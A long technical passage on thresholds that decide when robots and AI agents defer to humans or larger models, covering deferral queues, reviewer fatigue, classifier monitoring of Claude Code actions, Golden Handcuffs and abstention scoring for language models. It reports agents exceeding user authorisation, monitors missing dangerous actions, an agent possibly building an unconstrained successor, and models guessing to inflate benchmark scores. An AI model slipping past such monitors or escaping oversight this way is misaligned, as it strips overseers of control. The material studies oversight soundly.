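Suppose the porter mistakenly waves the robot on in 20% of the novel states he inspects. Halting then prevents less harm, so c_M falls from 500 to 400 and the best threshold rises from 1.73 to about 1.8. The average cost per decision roughly doubles, from 0.093 to 0.183, and moving the threshold reduces it only to 0.182. The hospital would gain far more by teaching porters what to look for than by adjusting the threshold.

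### When the helper has a queue

Suppose one porter answers the alarms of a fleet of robots that together make 1,000 decisions an hour. At a threshold of 1.73, they halt about 43 times an hour. The porter can deal with 60 halts an hour on average, and both the timing of the halts and the time each one takes vary at random. By the standard formula for such a queue, a halted robot is out of action for an average of 1/(60 − 43) hours, or about three and a half minutes.

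At 1,300 decisions an hour, the average rises to 13 minutes. Each extra halt also delays the robots behind it, by a total of about eight and a half minutes at the lower workload and more than two and a half hours at the higher one. Above about 1,400 decisions an hour, the queue grows without limit. The false-alarm cost c_F and the best threshold therefore both depend on how many robots are already waiting.

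Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem on social networks. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. In their model, a classifier first keeps or removes each post, and the system then decides whether to send it for review. A wrong decision does harm in every period until a reviewer corrects it or the post's lifetime ends. The system sends a post for review if

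β·r·ℓ ≥ Q,

where r is the expected loss per period without a review, ℓ is the post's lifetime and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The left side is proportional to the loss that a review could prevent, and the right side stands for the delay that the post would cause. The constant β is 1 divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime. With two types of post and lifetimes of 200 periods, β is 1/20. A post with an expected loss of 0.5 per period joins the queue if no more than five posts of its type are waiting, while a post with an expected loss of 0.1 joins only if there is at most one.

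Lykouris and Weng give an example of how a fixed rule can fail. One post arrives per period, and reviewers can handle only half of the posts. If the system sends them none, nobody corrects its mistakes, and if it sends them all, the queue grows until most posts expire before anyone sees them. In both cases, the loss beyond an ideal benchmark grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime, whereas under the queue rule it grows at most with the square root of that lifetime. In a simulation where the review team's capacity repeatedly dropped from nine reviewers to two, the queue rule stayed close to the benchmark and beat five rules that ignored the queue, including one based on the true arrival rates and staffing levels.

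The reviewers' answers also train the classifier, so it can't learn about kinds of cases that are never sent to them. In one simulation, a rule based only on the immediate benefit of each review sent no videos to reviewers, so the classifier never learned that 95% of them were harmful. Reserving a place in the queue for posts that the classifier needed to learn about solved the problem.

Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers are always right, however long the queue. If porters hurry when several robots are waiting, congestion will also raise their error rate.

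### Fatigue and drift

The helper may tire as the system hands over more cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models the helper's accuracy as a function of the number of cases already handed over. Accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. In one example, it starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. The system uses both the current case and the helper's workload to decide whether to hand over, and it is trained by reinforcement learning with limits on how many cases the helper handles.

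Asking now therefore adds a hidden loss later. In the earlier example, the machine errs 5% of the time, an error counts as a loss of 100, and a question counts as a loss of 1. If each question raises the helper's error rate by 0.01 percentage points on the next 50 questions, it adds 0.5 to the expected loss. The total loss from asking is then 1.5, so the machine should ask only helpers who err less than 3.5% of the time, instead of 4%.

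Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods when the person handles the same share of cases. But they used simulated people who followed the assumed curve and did not recover until the next session.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) defer at time t if the helper is at least as likely as the classifier to be right at that moment. They don't assume a particular curve for the helper's accuracy over time. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning.

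Mou and colleagues compare two ways of tracking changes in a helper's accuracy during a session. One trains a separate "defer" output for each position in the session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier cases and takes the helper's latest known result as an input. They tested on CIFAR-10 photographs, using simulated helpers whose accuracy followed the curves of three real annotators. The recurrent version raised the combined system's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

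Most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Withholding all feedback about the helper's results reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points, although feedback mattered more when the helper's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. The system gets feedback only on the cases it hands over, so if it stops handing cases to a tired helper, it can't detect when that helper has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest handing over an occasional case to check.

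In these systems, the machine takes over when the helper gets tired. That is reasonable when the classifier's confidence is reliable, but the robot's alarm means the confidence may be unreliable. If the porter is exhausted and the state looks novel, the robot should wait for another porter.

### People approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, provides evidence of how people respond to repeated requests for permission. It originally asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures alone don't show carelessness, because if one prompt in 1,000 concerned a dangerous action, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

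A controlled test gives better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full table:

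| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People blocked about 5% of the commands that the classifier allowed. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a person, the share blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. As with the obstacles in the dark corridor, a helper adds little when it fails on the same cases as the machine.

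The testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, each prompt takes one unit of the user's time, and users never block a safe action. Asking about every action is then worthwhile only if letting a dangerous action run is worse than losing about 5,900 units of time early in a session, or 20,000 after 50 prompts.

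The test measured only misses. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the result doesn't show which reviewer better balances misses and false alarms. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

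### What the second classifier stage costs

Anthropic's earlier post gives both error rates for auto mode's classifier, which works in two stages. The first is a fast filter instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

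| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most needless blocks but lets more bad actions through. If one action in 1,000 is bad, the number of needless blocks it prevents for each extra miss is

(0.999 × 0.081)/(0.001 × 0.104) ≈ 780.

The two-stage system is therefore the best of the three options only if a miss is between about five and 780 times as bad as a needless block. Below that range, having no classifier is better, and above it, the fast filter alone is better. The base rate of one bad action in 1,000 is an assumption. If only one in 10,000 were bad, the upper limit would be about 7,800.

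The 52 cases leave a lot of uncertainty. The 17% miss rate is nine cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% is not a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. The stages differ by about five cases. The 95% interval for that difference is about 4% to 21%, so the limit could be anywhere from about 400 to 2,000 needless blocks.

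A needless block does little harm in Claude Code, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another way to do the task. If that takes ten seconds, 780 needless blocks waste a little over two hours. Anthropic's list of past incidents includes an attempt to run migrations on a production database, and such a mistake could easily do more harm than that delay. At a base rate of one in 1,000, this comparison would favour using the fast filter alone, unless frequent blocks did some further harm.

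### Returning control after repeated blocks

Auto mode counts the actions it blocks. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it returns control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. This second threshold applies to the agent's recent record instead of a single action, and it triggers a stronger fallback.

A single block is weak evidence of trouble. With both stages and a base rate of one in 1,000, only about 17% of blocks would be justified, so making the agent try something else is a proportionate response. Three blocks in a row are much stronger evidence. If errors were independent, three safe actions would all be blocked about once in 16 million times, and three bad ones 57% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since a classifier that misjudges what the user authorised will probably block the next attempt too. Handing over still makes sense in that case,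 because the agent is stuck and the user can clear up the misunderstanding.

With the second stage, needless blocks also take longer to reach the limit of 20. They would reach it after about 5,000 safe actions on average, compared with about 235 with the first stage alone. Used alone, the first stage would therefore keep sending users back to approving actions by hand, the task at which the testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

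People may pay more attention to questions that are rarer and more substantial. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, so the difference doesn't show that asking less often would make people more careful.

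## Stopping and asking for help over a whole task

Most of the thresholds so far treat each decision separately, but during a task the agent's choice affects later decisions. An agent that carries on may learn more about whatever triggered the alarm, or it may pass the last point where it could have stopped safely. An agent that asks now may not need to ask about the same thing again.

### Handing over now or later

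At each step, the agent should compare handing over now with continuing for one more step and then choosing again. Let V_t(s) be the lowest expected cost from step t to the end of the task when the agent is in state s. Then

V_t(s) = min{H_t(s), c_t(s) + E[V_{t+1}(s′)]},

where H_t(s) is the expected cost of handing over now, c_t(s) is the cost of taking one more step alone, and E averages over the possible next states s′. The agent should hand over when H_t(s) is the smaller of the two. A designer calculates V backwards from the last step, where there is no later chance to hand over.

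Statisticians call deciding when to stop and ask for help an optimal stopping problem. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off for agents built on language models. Waiting may show whether the agent needs help, but the agent may meanwhile take an irreversible action that rules out good ways of finishing the task.

Suppose the delivery robot is beside an alcove when it sees something odd beyond a fire door. Stopping in the alcove costs 1. If it first drives up to the door for a clear view and then stops, it blocks the doorway, which costs 10. Driving on through a novel state costs 501, as before. Let p be the probability that the state beyond the door is novel, and suppose the clear view never causes a false alarm.

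| If the robot rolls up to the door | Expected cost of waiting | Stop in the alcove if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises every novel state and can still stop | 10p | 10% |
| It misses one novel state in ten | 59p | 1.7% |
| It can no longer stop in time | 501p | 0.2% |

The last row is the single-decision threshold, which is right only if the robot has no later chance to stop. With a good view and a usable exit ahead, that threshold is about fifty times too cautious. A robot that counted only the harm done by its next movement would not be cautious enough. Rolling up to the door hurts nobody, so the robot would always do it, even when it could not stop afterwards.

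Asking is also more worthwhile when the agent can reuse the answer. Suppose the robot will pass the same taped-down cable 20 times, and relying on its own judgement has an expected cost of 0.3 each time. A question that costs 1 is not worth asking for a single pass, but it is if the answer settles all 20, because it then avoids a total expected cost of 6.

Asking questions can also make later ones more of a burden, as when porters become tired or busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for this by adding a penalty in each round for every query still waiting in the queue.

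Sometimes the agent can look for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a task that lacks only one piece of information, and proves that some optimal policy keeps searching and asks only after a set number of failed searches. For example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the information is in the agent's files, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. A search costs 0.1 and a question costs 0.5. The first search has a 30% chance of making the question unnecessary, so it is worth 0.15. After one failure, the next search is worth about 0.11. After two, it is worth about 0.07, which is less than it costs, so the agent should ask.

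### Deferral in medical treatment

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) applies the same comparison to treatment. A system follows a fixed policy but can let a clinician choose the treatment at any step. The clinician decides for that step only, and then the system chooses again.

The method compares two plans that differ only in who acts now. Both include whatever handovers the system would make later. If V_M is the total expected reward when the machine acts now and V_E is the total when the expert does, the system defers when

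P(V_M < V_E − c) > τ.

Here c is the reward deducted for a handover, and τ is how probable it must be that the handover is worth that deduction. The probability reflects uncertainty about how patients respond to treatment. The system draws many plausible models of the patient from the available records and calculates both totals in each. If V_E − c is the higher total in 70 of 100 models, the probability is 0.7.

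This rule differs from minimising expected cost because it depends only on how often the expert would do better, not on how much better. Suppose the expert would save 500 units in 1% of the models and nothing in the rest, and a handover costs 1 unit. The average saving is 5 units, so the system should defer. Under this rule, it would defer only if τ were below 0.01, so it would not defer with τ = 0.5. A designer worried about rare disasters would have to set τ very low or use the average saving instead.

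Joshi and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial task with eight states and 15 steps. State 6 had a reward of −5, and all the others had a reward of 1. In states 2, 3 and 4, the machine chose actions that made state 6 more likely. When deferring carried no penalty, a version of the method based only on immediate reward deferred in state 6, too late to avoid the −5. The full method deferred in states 2, 3 and 4, even though each had a reward of 1.

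The second test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the patient's responses gradually changed over 24 hours. The third and fourth used the records of 32,960 people with HIV, whose virus evolves in response to the drugs. The table gives the total reward in each test, excluding the penalty for handovers.

| | Artificial task | Diabetes | HIV, first study | HIV, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
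| Machine alone | −1.80 | 13.20 | 5.84 | 3.29 |
| Expert alone | 5.49 | 34.24 | 14.12 | 5.63 |
| Deferral based on immediate reward | 5.58 | 36.82 | 9.67 | 4.59 |
| Deferral based on the whole task | 8.03 | 36.93 | 14.79 | 8.75 |
| Share of steps deferred by the whole-task method | 51% | 40% | 34% | 46% |

Looking ahead made almost no difference for diabetes, where the effects of insulin appear quickly, but a large difference for HIV, where a poor choice of drug can lead to resistance years later. Allowing for uncertainty about the patient model also mattered. In the first HIV study, using a single model instead of many reduced the reward from 14.79 to 9.31.

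The whole-task method also did better than the expert alone in all four tests, though in the first HIV study the gap was barely larger than its margin of error. However, the expert in the diabetes test was a second learned policy, not a clinician. The HIV results are estimates from past records, not from patients treated by this method. The method also needs records of experts acting in the new conditions, so it suits a gradual change in a hospital's patients better than a sudden hazard.

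### A threshold that changes during the task

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small language model that can hand a question to a larger one partway through its answer. The symbols are:

- T, the number of steps in a full answer, and t, the current step;
- b, the probability that the small model's finished answer will be right, given the evidence so far;
- q, the probability that the larger model will be right;
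- κ, the computing cost of each further step by the small model;
- γ, the cost of handing over;
- L, the cost of a wrong final answer.

Handing over now has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L. Finishing alone has an expected cost of (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L. The first is lower when

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

The small model should therefore hand over more readily when the larger one is reliable, when errors are serious, or when it still has many steps left. With q = 0.9, L = 1, κ = 0.002, γ = 0.15 and T = 40, the threshold is 0.828 at the first step, 0.79 halfway through and 0.75 at the end.

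The formula compares handing over now with never handing over, so it leaves out the choice of waiting for more evidence. In this example, a handover has an expected cost of 0.25 whenever it happens. Suppose five more steps, costing 0.01, would reveal whether the small model's answer was going to be right. If so, finishing it would cost about another 0.07. If not, the model could still hand over for 0.25. Waiting is then better than handing over immediately if

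0.01 + 0.07b + 0.25(1 − b) < 0.25,

which is true whenever b is above about 0.06. Early in the answer, the model should therefore continue unless it is almost certain to fail.

Shaikh finds the best thresholds by working backwards from the last step. They rise from 0.02 to 0.08 during the answer, then jump to 0.75 at the end, when no more evidence can arrive. He proves that if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the answer will be right, the best rule is always a threshold on b that depends on the step.

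The thresholds don't always rise steadily. When κ is ten times as high, the best threshold is close to 1 for the first 20 steps, because finishing the answer would cost more than handing over. It then drops to about 0.20 near step 37 and rises to 0.30 by step 39.

He tested the rules on 40,000 simulated questions, of which the small model could answer 60%.

| Rule | Questions handed over | Right answers | Total cost per question |
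|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0% | 60.1% | 0.479 |
| Always hand over | 100% | 90.1% | 0.249 |
| The formula above | 68% | 93.4% | 0.195 |
| Best thresholds, working backwards | 40% | 96.0% | 0.151 |

The formula handed over 62% of the questions at the first step, before there was much evidence of whether the small model could answer them. A single constant threshold, tuned on the simulation, did almost as well as the best thresholds, with 95.8% of answers correct for the same amount of computation. The combined system beat the larger model partly because the simulation gave that model a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, however hard it was. In reality, both models tend to fail on hard questions.

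Bad probability estimates did more damage than a simple rule. When Shaikh made 30% of the questions that the small model would get wrong look like ones it would get right, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of questions handed over fell from 47% to 37%, although the model needed just as much help as before. A novel state could have the same effect on an agent that estimates its chance of success from familiar states.

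In a test with real models, a small Qwen programming model solved 62.3% of 257 tasks and a larger one solved 80.9%. The larger model could solve 54 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. The pair then solved 74.7% of the tasks while generating 2% fewer tokens (pieces of text) than the small model alone. Waiting until the small model finished before deciding gave about the same accuracy as handing over partway, but took 41% more tokens than the small model alone.

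These token counts understate how much computing handing over takes, because each token from the larger model takes several times as much. The test also used a constant threshold, so it doesn't show whether thresholds that change during the answer would do better in practice.

Waiting adds little to the expected loss here because the small model can do no harm before it hands over. Suppose instead that each step had a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting a database, a loss equal to 100 wrong answers. Each step would then add 0.1 to the expected loss, bringing the total for the five-step wait to more than 0.5, twice the expected loss of handing over at once. An agent should therefore ask for help earlier when it could do more harm while gathering evidence.

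### When one mistake is permanent

The designer has to know something about the danger to put a figure like 1 in 1,000 on it. Plaut and colleagues consider an agent that starts out knowing nothing. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell them apart without trying one. No learning method can guarantee a good result unless the agent has some prior knowledge, can undo its mistakes, or can get help.

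A common way of scoring learning agents hides this problem because it compares the agent's reward with the best available from the states the agent reaches. Once the agent is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so it scores perfectly from then on. Plaut and colleagues instead run the agent and a mentor separately from the same starting state. Regret is the difference between their total rewards, so if the agent enters Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven, regret grows at every later step.

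Their agent has an ordinary learning algorithm that proposes an action at each step. It also keeps a list of states in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, along with what the mentor did there. It then does the following:

1. It finds the nearest listed state in which the mentor took the proposed action.
2. If that state is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and adds the new state to the list.
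3. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

The first step matters for safety. If a porter once showed the robot how to wait beside a hose, the robot has no evidence that driving over a similar hose is safe, so it would have to ask first.

The guarantee relies on local generalization, the assumption that what the mentor does in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. Copying the mentor's action from a state at distance d adds at most G·d to the probability of catastrophe, for some constant G. If G is 2 percentage points per metre and ε is half a metre, a copied action adds at most one percentage point.

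One percentage point may be acceptable once, but not at every step of a long task. A permanent mistake can also lose all future reward, so the miss cost grows with the time remaining. Plaut and colleagues therefore make ε smaller for longer tasks, setting it to T^(−1/(n+1)) for a task with T steps and n-dimensional states. When n = 2, ε is 0.1 for 1,000 steps and 0.01 for a million.

They prove that the regret and the number of questions both grow no faster than about

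T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

This grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question both approach zero. The agent does nearly as well as the mentor while rarely asking for help. The mentor need not be perfect, since regret only compares the agent with the mentor.

However, the rate is very slow when states have many dimensions. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

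| Dimensions | Bound on questions per step, after a million steps | Steps before the bound falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The agent has to ask about states throughout the space, and the number of regions to cover grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each region is a tenth of a unit wide, it takes ten regions to cover a unit line and ten billion to cover a ten-dimensional unit cube. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee would be useful only if the robot could describe its situation with a few numbers.

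The proof also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, measures distances exactly and knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that contains the mentor's. Measuring distances exactly amounts to having a perfect novelty detector, which no one has. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded data would reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

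A related paper, *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), removes the mentor. The agent can act and risk a loss of any size, or do nothing for a guaranteed reward of zero. Its average regret can still approach zero if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. This is impossible if every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent has no safe way to learn when acting is better than doing nothing. The result also depends on doing nothing being safe, and a robot that stops in a doorway can cause harm by blocking it.

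### Golden Handcuffs

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an agent cautious by changing its beliefs about rewards. The real rewards are always between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it could also receive −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and could, as far as it knows, receive −L.

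The agent predicts the average of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. It normally acts to maximise this prediction, but when the prediction falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over until the prediction recovers. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from what they do.

To see how L sets the threshold, let p be the probability the agent assigns to receiving −L from now on. Its predicted value is then at most

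(1 − p)·1 + p·(−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p,

which reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). In effect, the mentor's takeover counts as a value of −1. A needless takeover therefore costs up to 2, the gap between 1 and −1, and a miss costs L − 1, the gap between −1 and −L. Putting these into c_F/(c_F + c_M) gives the same threshold. With L = 99, the mentor takes over at a probability of 2% or lower. With L = 1,001, that figure is 1 in 501, the delivery robot's original threshold.

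The agent never receives −L, so p comes entirely from its prior beliefs. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to shorter programs. Some of these environments behave normally until a particular event first happens, then give −L forever. Past rewards cannot rule them out, because the event has never happened. If a short program can recognise the event, these environments have considerable weight, and the prediction drops.

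The safety theorem makes this precise. Let K be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that recognises an event. There is a constant C, the same for all events, such that if

L ≥ 2^(K + C),

the reward-maximising part of the agent will never take an action that brings about the event before a mentor has done so. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the required L. The proof doesn't put a number on C, so a designer cannot tell how large L must be to rule out a given accident. The protection also weakens with repetition. Once the event has happened often enough, the agent may bring it about itself.

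The capability theorem says that after T steps, the agent has matched or beaten its best mentor on all but slightly more than T^(2/3) of them, up to a small tolerance. Unlike the bound of Plaut and colleagues, the exponent doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Ebtekar and Cohen also bound the expected number of steps on which low predictions trigger a takeover, at

L/(1 − d) · ln(1/w),

where d is the discount factor, which sets how much less each later reward counts, and w is the weight that the agent's initial beliefs give to the true environment. This limit doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it is proportional to L. Doubling L therefore halves the probability that triggers a takeover and doubles the limit on takeovers, much as lowering an alarm threshold reduces misses and adds false alarms.

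With L = 1,001, d = 0.99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit is about 6.9 million steps, though the actual number could be much lower. The random takeovers also become rare only slowly. Under the theorem's schedule, with the same d, mentors would still control about 70% of steps after a million steps and 4% after a trillion.

The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge other limits. Like the robot that avoids both lava and pots of gold, the agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so it could not achieve an unprecedented success, even a simple one, that was beyond its mentors. The mentors must also be safe. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who took over the original might be unable to stop the successor.

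The approach doesn't rely on the written reward to determine how bad a miss is. A robot whose reward ignores hoses would still hand over at its first hose if L were large enough. But the designer has to choose L, just as the hospital chose 500, and the choice is harder because L also has to make up for the low probability the agent gives to any one unprecedented danger.

### Thresholds tested in 19 environments

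*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tests how well practical rules determine when to ask for help. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), has three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. A "novice" policy has mastered an easier or different version of each task, and an expert policy can do the test version. At every step, a coordination rule determines which policy acts.

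The designer of the rule can use the novice and the training tasks but has no access to the expert or the test tasks. The hospital is in a similar position before an unexpected hazard. To choose a threshold, Danesh and colleagues imitated the test by letting a deliberately undertrained novice ask the normally trained novice for help on the training tasks.

Each step the expert takes reduces the net reward by α times the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points over 50 steps and α is 0.5, each expert step subtracts 0.1 points. At α = 1, leaving everything to the expert gives a net reward of about zero. The final score combines the results for several values of α between 0 and 1, so it favours rules that do reasonably well at many values.

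The study compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies in 19 environments, and no method came first in more than three of them. One of the more successful methods asked for help at random, with a probability tuned in the imitation test. Rules based on the novice's confidence in its next action clearly beat Deep SVDD, a neural novelty detector, in ten environments.

Random asking may have done well because almost everything in a test task can be somewhat unfamiliar. A novelty score then does little to show which steps matter, and most of the benefit comes from asking roughly the right number of times. The value of asking also depends on whether the expert would do better than the novice from there. For example, a video game's background may look strange without affecting play. Help may matter more at a familiar-looking ledge, if that is the last place where the novice can avoid a fall.

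Danesh and colleagues replaced one part of the process at a time to find what limited performance. Choosing thresholds with full knowledge of the test conditions brought little improvement in most environments, so badly set thresholds were not the main problem. Replacing the threshold rules with neural networks trained on the test tasks, with access to the expert, improved results substantially in ten environments. The networks could combine many features of the situation, but some of the improvement may come from their training on the test tasks.

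The comparison with the novelty detector is less conclusive. Danesh and colleagues tried only one type of detector, with its default settings, and they gave two conflicting descriptions of whether a high or a low score triggers a handover. Counting first places also reveals little about how far apart the methods were, since 23 nearly equal methods would share the wins too. The experts were simulated, and the penalty for asking for help stayed the same throughout each task.

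Even so, the results suggest that a good novelty detector is not necessarily a good guide to when to ask. In Shaikh's simulation, a constant threshold worked almost perfectly, but it was applied to an accurate probability of success, and waiting did no harm. The delivery robot's novelty score is neither a probability of success nor a measure of how close the robot is to its last safe stopping place. Before relying on a threshold, the hospital should test the robot on whole deliveries and check that the threshold does better than asking equally often at random.

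## Whether language-model agents follow cost-based thresholds

In the delivery robot, a few lines of code compare the novelty score with the threshold, so the hospital's costs take effect whatever else the robot has learned. With a language model, a user could instead explain in ordinary words how bad a mistake would be and let the model decide when to answer, ask or stop. The model would then have to estimate how likely it is to be right and use both that estimate and the stated harm of a mistake to decide. Most tests of whether models do this use questions with known answers, where saying "I don't know" stands in for stopping.

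### Chow's rule as a way of marking tests

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that tests should state a confidence target t with each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

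which is positive only when p is above t.

Subtracting each score from 1 gives a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 1/(1 − t) for an error. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) uses the same conversion. Chow's rule is to answer only when the probability of error is at most the loss from rejecting divided by the loss from an error, which here is 1 − t. This is equivalent to the language model's rule of answering only when the probability of being right is at least t. With t = 0.9, the losses are 0, 1 and 10, the same as the delivery robot's when it labels obstacles, so the robot and the language model should both answer only if they are at least 90% sure.

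At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. At 75%, the two choices are equal. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but that would put the break-even point at two thirds.)

The follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives the correct penalty and an equivalent rule that is easier to explain. Under this rule, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and declining earns t. If declining earns 0.75, it is better than giving an answer with a 70% chance of being right, which earns 0.70 on average.

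### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Ordinary accuracy corresponds to a threshold of t = 0. Errors and "I don't know" both score zero, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing raises its expected accuracy from 60% to 64% but adds an expected 36 errors. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the same guesses would lower its expected total from 60 points to −44.

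Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks in 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Developers choose between models partly by such scores, so they may prefer a model that guesses.

In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues reported that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8%, and declined the rest. Per hundred questions, o4-mini gave 4.6 more right answers but made 56 more errors. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns zero, GPT-5-mini scores higher whenever an error loses more than about 0.08 points. When the prompt told both models never to decline, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test came from declining more often, not from being less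 able to answer.

In February 2026, four larger models were given the same questions, with and without a statement of the scoring rule. The table shows the average score per question when a wrong answer loses 1 point, which means a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
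| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the rule improved every score, and all four models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

### Poor calibration and disobedience

Different mistakes can produce the same negative score. Suppose two models are each right on 60% of a set of questions, and t is 0.9. The first reports 95% confidence in every answer, and the second reports 60%. Both answer every question, so both average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points per question.

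The first model withholds answers when its stated confidence is below the threshold, but that confidence is badly calibrated. The second model has well-calibrated confidence but answers even when it is below the threshold. A program that withheld every answer with a stated confidence below 90% would fix the second model's problem but wouldn't help the first, which needs better confidence estimates. Testing a model with and without such a program is therefore one way to tell which problem it has.

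In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (January 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether ten models answered only when their confidence was high enough to justify risking a penalty. Each prompt stated the penalty for an error, from 0 to 100 points, and the model answered or declined and also gave its confidence. With a penalty of 100, it should have answered only if it was at least 99% sure. The questions came from a school mathematics test, a graduate science test and Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions.

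On the hardest set, the share of questions the models declined hardly changed as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, so they were not raising it to justify answering. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

The next table shows results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. Scores are scaled so that a wrong answer loses about one point whatever the penalty, and a model that declines every question scores zero.

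| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score when the model decides | Score when a program applies the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
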